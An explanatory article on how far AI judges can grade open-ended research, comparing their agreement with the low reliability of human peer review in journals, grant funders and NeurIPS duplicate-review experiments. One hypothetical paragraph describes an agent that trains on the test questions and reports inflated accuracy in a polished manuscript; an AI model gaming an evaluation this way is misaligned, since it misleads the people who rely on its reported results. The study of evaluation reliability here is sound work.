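# How reliably AI judges can grade open-ended research, given how little human reviewers agree

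## What AI judges are asked to grade, and how agreement is measured

AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, search the web and work unattended for hours or days, now carry out research projects and write up the results as papers. Research-automation evaluations test how well agents do research, on tasks ranging from a single step, such as reproducing a published result, to a whole paper. In the most open-ended of these tests, the agent submits a manuscript with its code and experiment logs. There is no answer key, because nobody has answered the research question yet, so someone has to judge how good the work is. Experts could do this, but their time is scarce. In *PaperBench*, an evaluation in which agents try to replicate published machine-learning papers, grading a single attempt can take an expert tens of hours (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Many evaluations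 therefore use an AI judge, which is a language model, or an agent built on one, that grades a piece of work.

These grades matter for both forecasts of AI progress and safety policy. Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, yet Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, write that there is little evidence that agents can handle open-ended questions. Starace and colleagues offer their test as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out the precautions each company will take as its models become more capable. Some claims depend entirely on an AI judge. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built one system that produces complete machine-learning papers and another, the Automated Reviewer,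 that grades them. They found that the papers improve as the underlying models improve, and they expect this trend to continue, but the scores behind it came from the Automated Reviewer. If those scores reflect something other than the quality of the research, such as fluent prose, the trend does too.

### Three grading tasks

The easiest task to define is checking a stated requirement. A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, and each criterion graded separately is a rubric item. The PaperBench rubrics, written with help from the replicated papers' original authors, contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items for 20 papers. A typical item is whether the agent's code trains a particular model with the settings listed in the paper. The method can also work where no reference solution exists. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose an unpublished follow-up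 to one of their own papers and to name the conditions that a successful attempt must meet, then turned those conditions into rubric items. But one of their items, whether the manuscript reads like a journal-quality contribution, calls for an opinion about quality.

Scoring overall quality means giving a number to the whole work or to broad dimensions of it. *InsightPro* (2026), a study of machine-generated research ideas, used six such dimensions, including novelty, importance and soundness. Other studies ask for a single score from 1 to 10. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) warns that models tend to inflate grades when they score papers one at a time in this way.

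A judge can also read two works and pick the better one, which avoids the need for a scale. A rating system like those used in chess then turns many such verdicts into a ranking. Language models can favour whichever text comes first, so *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compared AI-written economics papers with human-written ones, showed the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. The ranking shows only relative quality, so the best paper in a weak field may still be unpublishable.

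How well judges agree depends heavily on the task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real scientific papers and had a panel of three models decide whether a given review had caught each one. The panel could look up the planted error, and the models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A second panel, which included two of the same models, decided whether criticisms of the unaltered papers identified real problems or were false alarms. Its verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. The panels were nearly the same, so most of the drop probably comes from having no known answer to check against. High agreement when checking for known errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can score overall quality.

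### How a judge produces a grade

An AI judge works from a prompt, a text that contains the instructions and the material to be graded. In PaperBench, the judge grades one rubric item at a time. Its prompt contains the original paper, the full rubric, the item and the agent's submission. From the submission, the judge sees source code for items about an implementation, and logs and output files for items about a result. Submissions are often too long for the model to read whole, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten. It then returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and a program combines these grades into a weighted average.

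The Automated Reviewer imitates conference review instead. Its prompt tells the model that it is a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, then provides the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the text of the paper. The model scores the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and decides whether to accept or reject it. It does this five times, and a further call to the same model merges the reviews into one verdict. It never sees the code or the logs, and it doesn't search the literature.

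Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change an AI judge's grades. When Yamada and colleagues added an instruction to accept papers if in doubt, the share of rejected papers that the model wrongly accepted rose from 45% to 88%. An instruction to reject them if in doubt lowered it to 18%. A judge's severity therefore depends partly on how the prompt is written, and its raw acceptance rate means little until someone calibrates it against human decisions.

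### Where the human grades come from

Most of those human decisions come from peer review, which journals, conferences and funders use to choose what to publish or pay for. A conference usually sends each submission to three or four researchers in the field, who work separately and each fill in a form with scores and written comments. A senior researcher, often called an area chair, reads the reviews and any reply from the authors and recommends a decision, which the conference's organisers confirm. At a journal, an editor does this job, often without numerical scores. Funders use a similar procedure for proposed research: reviewers score the proposals, a committee meets to discuss the scores, and the agency funds proposals in ranked order until the money runs out. Selective venues reject most submissions. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, accepted 32% of its main-conference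 submissions in 2025.

Researchers compare an AI judge's grades with human grades, called reference ratings. These may come from a conference's archives or from experts the researchers recruit. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual practice in their field, software engineering: taking the mean or median of several people's ratings, treating it as the correct answer, and reporting how closely the judge agrees with it. They object that the single number hides how much the people differed. In one of their datasets, six raters scored the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, on a scale from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the notes, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, which makes it hard to call the median correct.

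A judge's agreement score also needs to be compared with how well humans agree. In *InsightPro*, three experts scored 72 ideas. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and the strongest AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a panel's combined scores, and individual reviewers with the same panel.

Such comparisons are easy to bias by accident. The median of a panel smooths out individual quirks, so a judge compared with the median has an easier target than a person compared with another person. Including a reviewer's own score in the panel's average has the opposite effect, because it inflates that reviewer's agreement with the panel. He et al. avoid both problems by holding out each human in turn and comparing that person with the median of the rest. By this measure, the best judges from three earlier studies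 all scored below the human raters overall. Even in a fair comparison, no judge can correlate perfectly with noisy ratings.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of works to which two graders give the same answer. It is easy to understand and misleads badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that two reviewers each read the same 100 papers, and that each accepts 12 and rejects 88:

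| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A and B agree on 80 of the 100 papers, but of the 12 papers that A would accept, B would accept only 2. If each had chosen 12 papers at random, they would on average both accept 1.4% of the papers (0.12 × 0.12) and both reject 77.4% (0.88 × 0.88), for a total agreement of 78.9%.

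Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is taken out, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two reviewers it is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05. A similar percentage of agreement can give a much higher kappa when both answers are common. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart-rate traces into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 traces abnormal and the other 9, so both answers are common, and their agreement on 17 traces (85%) gives a kappa of 0.69. With only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00. Many studies of AI judges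 use only a few dozen papers, so their estimates of agreement may also be imprecise. Some of those studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which applies a similar correction for chance to any number of raters and can give partial credit for near misses on a scale.

Two judges choosing between two works would agree about 50% of the time by chance. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked 50 people with graduate training to compare pairs of machine-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with a given person 68% of the time. Agreement between people was therefore 16% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and agreement between the AI judge and a person was 36% of the way. The study used only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the AI judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

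Balanced accuracy takes one set of decisions as the reference and averages the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that the judge classifies correctly. If A's decisions are the reference, B gets 2 of 12 acceptances right (17%) and 78 of 88 rejections right (89%), so B's balanced accuracy is 53%. A judge that rejected every paper would match A on 88 papers, compared with 80 for B, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Some studies instead report an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct with the share of papers accepted in the reference that the judge also accepts. F1 is low if either share is low.

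These measures apply only to yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that gives scores can be measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The AUC does not depend on a score cutoff for acceptance, so a judge that gives every paper an 8 or a 9 can still have a high AUC if the accepted papers get the 9s.

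Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses their ranks. If one grader always scores two points lower than another, their correlation is still 1. That gap doesn't affect a ranking of AI systems, but it can change which papers pass when they must reach a fixed score.

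The intraclass correlation starts from a simple model in which each score is the sum of a true score, which belongs to the work, and an error, which belongs to the reviewer and the occasion. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. For one reviewer's scores this share is the single-reviewer reliability, or R1, and the correlation between two reviewers estimates it. For the average score of k reviewers it is the panel reliability, or Rk:

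R1 = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Rk = true variance / (true variance + error variance / k)

If the error variance is twice the true variance between works, a single reviewer's reliability, R1, is 1/3. Averaging three independent reviewers cuts the error variance to a third and raises the reliability to 0.6. Reliability also depends on the pool of work. If the same reviewers grade a shortlist of similar papers with a quarter of the original true variance, R1 drops to 0.11, although they are as careful as before. Vanbelle and colleagues make the same point about kappa, which can be close to 0 despite 85% agreement when nearly all the cases are alike.

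### Agreement and correctness

In this model, a work's "true score" is the average score it would receive from an endless supply of comparable reviewers, all of whom could be mistaken. Inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters give the same work the same relative score, is therefore separate from validity, which is whether a grade measures what it is supposed to measure.

Suppose an agent reports that its new method raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. The manuscript is clear and well presented, but the code shows that the agent trained the model on the test questions. Two graders who read only the manuscript both give it 8 out of 10, so they agree completely but are wrong about whether the result is sound. A third grader reads the code and correctly gives it a 2. Adding this score lowers the panel's agreement, which makes the panel look less reliable.

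Repeatability, which is how often an AI judge gives the same grade when it regrades the same work, has this weakness too. Lee and colleagues had one judge grade 52 submissions four times each, including on whether each submission was both honest and complete. The judge failed all 52 on that criterion every time, so its verdicts were perfectly repeatable, but they would have been just as repeatable if it had failed everything without reading it.

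Agreement with human reviewers does not show that an AI judge's grades are correct either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. An AI judge that matched their scores exactly would therefore also fail to account for any errors they missed.

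## How far reviewers agree in the records of journals, funders and conferences

Journals, funders and conferences keep their reviewers' scores, and most submissions have more than one reviewer, so researchers can measure agreement across thousands of works without running an experiment. In most of these archives, the reliability of a single reviewer (R1) is between about 0.2 and 0.35, which means that differences between the works account for only about a fifth to a third of the variation in scores.

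### Journals

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) carried out the first meta-analysis of agreement in journal peer review, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*. They found 84 studies published between 1966 and 2008 and could use 48, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. Mean reliability was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40) in the studies that reported an intraclass or ordinary correlation between reviewers. The other studies reported Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.17, so agreement was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

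Reviewer agreement varied between studies far more than sampling error could explain. Bornmann and colleagues tested seven factors that might account for this, and five made no detectable difference: the scientific field, the decade, the statistic used, whether reviewers judged full papers or only abstracts, and whether they knew who the authors were. The evidence on fields is limited, because only seven of the 44 estimates came from the natural sciences.

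The other two reasons together explained 87% of the variation between studies. Larger studies found less agreement, with expected reliability falling from 0.40 at 100 manuscripts to 0.34 at 500. Studies that described the reviewers' rating scale also found less agreement than those that didn't. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the effect of study size to publication bias, since small studies that find little agreement are hard to publish, and they treat a missing description of the scale as a sign of poor quality. They conclude that studies reporting high agreement are less credible than those reporting low agreement.

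If they are right, the average of 0.34 is too high. When they gave large studies much more weight, the average was 0.23. That method assumes reliability is the same everywhere, which the data contradict, but its result is close to what later researchers found in funders' complete archives.

### Grant proposals

Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals for individual research projects that the Austrian Science Fund received from 1999 to 2009. External experts, most of them from other countries, rated each proposal from 0 to 100. The reliability of a single reviewer's rating was 0.26.

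The fund based its decisions largely on the average rating. The Spearman–Brown formula, which combines the definitions of R1 and Rk, gives its reliability for k reviewers:

Rk = k × R1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

Austrian proposals had 2.82 reviews each on average, which gives their average rating a reliability of 0.50. Mutz and colleagues found that the reliability of a single review (R1) varied by research field, from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. They detected no effect of the applicant's age or gender, and the size of the grant made very little difference.

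Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, began with 134,991 reviews that four Norwegian funders collected between 2013 and 2024. Their study is a registered report, so other researchers approved the hypotheses and analysis plan before the analysis began. Removing incomplete records and applications without at least two reviews of the same type left 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications, all scored from 1 to 7. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for the same application. The mean distance was 0.57 points, which implies that two reviewers of the same application typically differed by about one point.

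They then used a regression to predict this distance from nine characteristics of the reviewers, the application and the review procedure. Reviews of the same application are not independent, and neither are reviews by the same person, so the model also estimates how much of the variation comes from differences between applications, reviewers, funding programmes and funders. The data are cross-classified, meaning that each application has several reviewers and each reviewer can score many applications.

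| Characteristic | Change in distance (points) | Share of the mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist external reviewers | +0.088 | 15% more |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | +0.072 | 13% more |
| Ten years later | −0.07 | 12% less |
| In-depth review | −0.032 | 6% less |
| Reviewers all of one gender, compared with an even split | −0.011 | 2% less |
| More varied grant sizes within the programme (one standard deviation) | −0.013 | 2% less |
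| More varied reviewer ages (one standard deviation) | +0.007 | 1% more |
| Size of the grant requested | no significant effect | |
| Share of young reviewers, a stand-in for inexperience | no significant effect | |

With so many reviews, even tiny effects are statistically significant. The largest effect in the table moves a score by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The data supported four of Hesselberg and colleagues' 15 predictions and significantly contradicted another four.

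External experts disagreed 15% more than other reviewers who did in-depth reviews, contrary to the prediction that specialists would agree more. The difference drops to about 10% when they are compared with ordinary panel members, because the model also counts external experts as in-depth reviewers, and the effects of being an external expert and of reviewing in depth partly cancel. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or that funders send them the most complicated applications.

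Differences in how strict reviewers are explain very little of their disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for its reviewer's usual severity would reduce the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Applications accounted for 24%, because some divided their reviewers more than others did. Funders appeared to account for another 17%, but this share almost vanished when the researchers left out the Kavli Trust, a small funder with only 12 reviewers. More than half (55%) remained unexplained, which fits the idea that most disagreement arises from how a particular reviewer reads a particular application.

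The reliability of a single Norwegian reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but the funders had 3 to 5.

The humanities had the highest reliability in the Austrian grant study and the most disagreement in the Norwegian one. Both can be true because reliability also depends on how much the proposals differ. Mutz and colleagues estimated that the variance between proposals was 80.6 in the humanities and 35.5 in the natural sciences. Subtracting these from the total variance leaves about 156 and 133 for disagreement among reviewers. Reviewers in the Austrian study therefore also disagreed more in absolute terms about humanities proposals than about natural science proposals, but the humanities proposals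 varied so much more in quality that reliability was higher.

### Machine-learning conferences

AI judges of research are most often compared with the scores of machine-learning conferences, where agreement is at the low end of this range. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, collected all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026 to compare them with AI-generated ones. Across 112,180 pairs of reviewers of the same paper, the correlation between their scores was 0.18. The reviewers gave these scores before the papers' authors replied, so they reflect first opinions.

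The correlation may partly reflect AI-generated reviews. A detector labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the calculation apparently includes them, because the number of pairs is about what all the reviews would produce. It is hard to tell whether they raise or lower the correlation. Baumann and colleagues found in a small sample that scores from two AI models agreed with each other much better than with human scores, so the effect depends on how often a paper received two AI-generated reviews.

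Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured agreement differently, as a benchmark for a model that predicts scientists' ratings of hypotheses. They used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences held between 2017 and 2025, with reviews on the website OpenReview, which lists each paper's reviewers in numbered slots (Reviewer 1, Reviewer 2 and so on). For pairs of papers from the same conference, they checked whether the scores in one slot ranked the two papers in the same order as the scores in another. Excluding ties, the two slots agreed 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

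This percentage understates how often two people would agree if both read both papers, because a slot holds a different person for each paper. Suppose everyone prefers paper A to paper B. Paper A's Reviewer 1 is strict and gives it a 5, while paper B's Reviewer 1 is lenient and gives it a 6. The scores in slot 1 then put B above A, although both reviewers would have ranked A first if they had read both papers.

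The correlations from the other archives have the same weakness, because the reviewers change from one work to the next and differences in their severity count as disagreement. In Norway, severity made up very little of the disagreement. If the same is true of conferences, the correlations understate agreement only slightly.

A percentage of pairs and a correlation are on different scales, but a rough conversion is possible. If scores follow a bell curve, two slots order a random pair of papers the same way with a probability of

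1/2 + arcsin(R1) / π

A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 56%, while a correlation of about 0.34 corresponds to 61%. The conversion is approximate because conference scores come in a few coarse steps and Bao and colleagues excluded ties. Some of the gap could come from the mixture of conferences and years, or from whether the scores date from before or after the reviewers' discussion, which Bao and colleagues do not specify.

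The Spearman–Brown formula puts the archives on a common footing, by showing how reliable the average of three reviewers would be in each:

| Archive | Size | One reviewer (R1) | Average of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal studies, pooled | 44 estimates | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 applications | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 proposals | 0.26 | 0.51 |
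| Kavli Trust | 297 applications | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Research Council of Norway | 21,627 applications | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Foundation Dam | 1,716 applications | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,490 papers | 0.18 | 0.40 |

### Strong proposals and narrow ranges

Critics of peer review take such figures as evidence that decisions depend too much on luck. Hesselberg and colleagues share this concern, arguing that the process lacks legitimacy if different reviewers would probably have reversed the decision. But reliability can also be low because the works under review are similar in quality, an effect known as restriction of range.

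The distance between reviewers' scores can be a misleading measure of agreement, as two of the Norwegian funders show. At the Foundation Dam, which funds health projects, reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four funders, at 0.54 points from the average, but R1 was the lowest, at 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, the distance was 1.00 point and R1 was higher, at 0.26. The standard deviation of all scores was only 0.84 at Dam, compared with 1.64 at Kavli. Dam's R1 was lower because the differences between its applications were smaller relative to the differences between its reviewers.

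The effect is most extreme in studies that include only successful proposals, which are often the only ones a funder will release. In a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded, the estimated reliability was zero, which some commentators cited as proof that peer review is arbitrary. But the sample was small, and with only a few reviewers per proposal, the usual methods can give an estimate of exactly zero even when the true value is higher. More importantly, the NIH had already chosen all 25 proposals over most of their competitors.

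NIH reviewers' scores show more agreement when they cover a full range of proposals. In a random sample of 2,076 applications, funded or not, R1 was 0.34, and the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.61. The estimate falls to zero when only the best-scoring two-thirds of these applications are included. Part of this fall is an artefact, because the same scores are used both to select the proposals and to measure agreement. Among proposals with similar averages, the better ones have often had unlucky reviews and the worse ones lucky reviews, which hides the real differences between them. The mock review did not have this problem, because its reviewers scored proposals that earlier reviewers had selected.

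Reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones, so a reliability of zero among the strong ones does not show that they score at random. But a funder with a low success rate makes most of its difficult decisions among strong proposals, where the scores give it little help. The same problem affects comparisons of AI judges with human scores, because agreement across all of a conference's submissions, including the hopeless ones, is weak evidence of agreement on the papers near the acceptance line.

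### Disagreement as useful diversity

Another defence of low agreement is that editors and funders want it. An editor might choose one specialist, who can check the method, and one generalist, who can judge whether the result matters to anyone else. Their scores may differ because they are answering different questions. Bornmann and colleagues cite two scholars who take this view. Bailar considered too much agreement a sign that the reviewers were too similar and some were redundant. Langfeldt argued that low agreement on a panel may show that it represents a wide range of views about what good research is.

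The Norwegian finding that specialists disagree more fits this account, but it fits equally well with the explanation that specialists get harder applications. Bornmann and colleagues cite a related argument by the sociologist of science Cole, who held that researchers in every discipline lack consensus about work at the frontier. On his view, reviewers often have no settled opinion to draw on.

Baumann and colleagues argue against automated review on the grounds that diversity among reviewers is valuable. They point out that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when a conference combines several reviews. AI reviewers tend to share their mistakes, so adding more of them helps less. High agreement among AI judges could therefore be a warning sign, even though the same level of agreement among independent humans would be reassuring.

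The argument from diversity supports written reviews better than it supports scores. If a specialist finds a fatal error and gives a paper 2, while a generalist admires the idea and gives it 8, an editor who reads both reviews learns about the error and can reject the paper. Someone who sees only the average of 5 learns about neither the error nor the appeal of the idea. With three or four reviewers per work, the average also depends on which kinds of expertise happened to be on the panel. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that nobody can rely on a thermometer if two readings taken moments apart differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the difference. Even when reviewers disagree for legitimate reasons, their average score is therefore a poor reference rating unless the panel is large enough to include most of the relevant views.

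It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is legitimate. A reviewer who spots something the others missed can score a paper as far from the average as one who misreads it. Telling these cases apart requires reading the comments and checking them against the paper, but Bornmann and colleagues noted that very few studies had compared reviewers' comments to find out why they disagreed.

### What archives leave out

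Funders and conferences match reviewers to submissions by expertise, each in its own way, so a difference in agreement between two kinds of reviewers can come from the submissions they were given. The same problem affects comparisons between fields. The Research Council of Norway supplied 84% of the reviews in the Norwegian analysis and nearly all of the variation between fields, so the result for the humanities may reflect how one organisation runs its humanities panels.

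Each reviewer in an archive also scores a given work only once. Following Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, Hesselberg and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation: a reviewer's general severity, the reviewer's particular reaction to one application, and passing influences such as mood, which might change the reviewer's score on another day. Separating the last two would require the same reviewer to score the same work twice. Even severity could not be estimated from the Austrian records, because 18,357 reviewers wrote 23,977 reviews and hardly any of them reviewed more than one proposal.

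Many panels and conferences let reviewers change their scores after reading each other's reviews, and the scores usually move closer together. This may happen because one reviewer pointed out an error the others had missed, which makes the new scores better, or because the others deferred to the most senior or most confident person in the room. Either way, final scores overstate how far reviewers agree independently. Some panels record only a single agreed score, so their records don't show whether the reviewers disagreed.

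For the same reason, agreement between individual reviewers does not show how reliable a panel's final decision is. A panel that discusses its scores could be more reliable than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts if discussion brings out errors, or less reliable if one member dominates. Hesselberg and colleagues note that the most direct test is to give the same applications to two independent panels and compare the results. Funders rarely pay for this, but a few machine-learning conferences have done it with submitted papers.

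## Experiments in which the same work was reviewed more than once

In 2014, NeurIPS put a tenth of its submissions through peer review twice. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They drew 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers at random into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand, so that each group had the expertise it needed. Each paper then went through the whole process twice, with at least three reviewers, an area chair and a reply from the authors each time. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out along the way, which left 166:

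| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| **Total** | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, which was close to what people had predicted. Cortes had predicted 25%, Lawrence 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. People reacted when they worked out what the table meant for accepted papers. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted (49%), and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted (50%). If NeurIPS had rerun its review with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected.

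The 26% looks mild because both committees rejected most papers, which guarantees a lot of agreement. Cohen's kappa takes this into account. The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74.1%. Two committees with the same acceptance rates that chose at random would agree on 61.3%:

chance agreement = (43/166 × 44/166) + (123/166 × 122/166) = 0.613

kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

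Agreement between the committees' decisions was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect. This is higher than the average kappa of 0.17 in the meta-analysis of journal reviewers, which is expected because each committee drew on at least three reviews.

The estimates for accepted papers are imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40. Cortes and Lawrence calculated that a second committee could accept anywhere from 38% to 64% of the papers the first accepted. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers had a duplicate and may have treated them slightly more kindly.

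### The 2021 repeat

In 2021, NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers believed that its reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, tested this by repeating the experiment on a larger scale. This time they told neither the reviewers nor the area chairs that any papers had a duplicate. Authors whose papers were duplicated found out just before they received their reviews, and were told to answer each set separately.

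Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review at that point, both committees accepted 99 and both rejected 462. Their authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the reviews. The committees made opposite recommendations on the remaining 203, or 23.0%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and kappa was 0.34.

These figures treat the withdrawn papers as agreed rejections, although neither committee had made a decision on them. Excluding those papers, the disagreement rate is 27% and kappa is 0.31. Either way, the results are close to those from 2014, so the conference's growth does not seem to have made its decisions noisier.

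Authors may have affected the result by defending one copy more thoroughly than the other, which could make the committees disagree more than they otherwise would. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers, authors commented only on that copy. NeurIPS eventually accepted only two of those 50 papers, so they can account for very few of the 203 splits. Smaller differences in effort may have mattered more, and they may explain why committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers but 25.8% of the others.

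Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had gone wrong. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. According to 48% of the responses, the paper was borderline and the committees didn't really disagree. In another 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Some splits were more than differences of taste, because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

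Many splits were close calls. The area chairs had marked the recommendations they would be willing to change, and the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if a split counts as agreement when either recommendation was marked.

The same marks make it possible to estimate what would happen if NeurIPS accepted fewer papers, or more. The strictest version in this table keeps only the papers chosen for a talk or a "spotlight", which are the conference's two forms of special recognition:

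| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

Like kappa, the last column gives the share of chance disagreement that the committees avoided. By this measure, accepting fewer papers would make decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more would make no difference. When very few papers are accepted, a paper usually needs luck with its reviewers as well as merit, and a second set of reviewers is unlikely to be as generous. The top row is the least certain, because the committees chose just 29 and 25 papers for special recognition and had only three in common. They also chose these papers partly for their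 broad appeal, which may be harder to agree on than quality.

In a parallel survey, the organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors of the same papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. They presumably knew the work far better than any reviewer did, so haste cannot be the whole explanation for disagreement among reviewers.

### How much of a score is opinion

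Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency of 2014 to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general severity or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for the three parts. Once they had corrected for severity, half of the variation in scores was subjective, in the sense that other reviewers did not share it:

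1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

This probably understates the subjective share. If half the variation in a single reviewer's corrected score comes from the paper, the single-reviewer reliability (R1) is 0.50, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the averages of two sets of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as consistent with their model's 0.50, but 0.50 is the predicted correlation between two individual reviewers, not between two averages. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies an R1 of about 0.29, which is within the range found in the archives of journals and funders. On that estimate, about 70% of the variation in a corrected score is opinion that a reviewer on the other committee would not share.

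The overlap in accepted papers is consistent with this. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and scores that were half subjective, two committees had about 63% of their accepted papers in common. The real committees had 50% in common. Cortes and Lawrence consider the difference small enough to be sampling error, which is possible with so few papers. But if the two committees' average scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.55, and each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, they should have close to 50% of their accepted papers in common, as the real committees did.

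The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another. The model would then attribute their shared opinion to the quality of the paper. In 2021, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.58 before the authors replied and 0.59 at the end, and the same calculation gives an R1 of slightly over 0.3.

### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the submissions' citation counts. They used the logarithm of each count because a few papers attract most of the citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, average scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited of the rejected papers they traced had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

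The study concludes that reviewers were good at recognising weak papers and poor at recognising strong ones. The first claim is generous, since a correlation of 0.22 means that scores account for about 5% of the variation in citations. The second also needs some caution, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a flawed standard, because they measure how much attention a paper received, not how sound it was.

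Among the accepted papers, two other ratings correlated more strongly with citations. Reviewers' marks for whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews, which was not meant as a judgement of the paper, correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that these papers also attract more citations.

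Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree almost perfectly, but their choices would be worthless. Some mistakes are inevitable, and Cortes and Lawrence argue that it may be better for committees to make different ones. If every committee shared a prejudice against a type of paper, they would all reject it, however often it was resubmitted.

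### Repeated reviews of grant proposals

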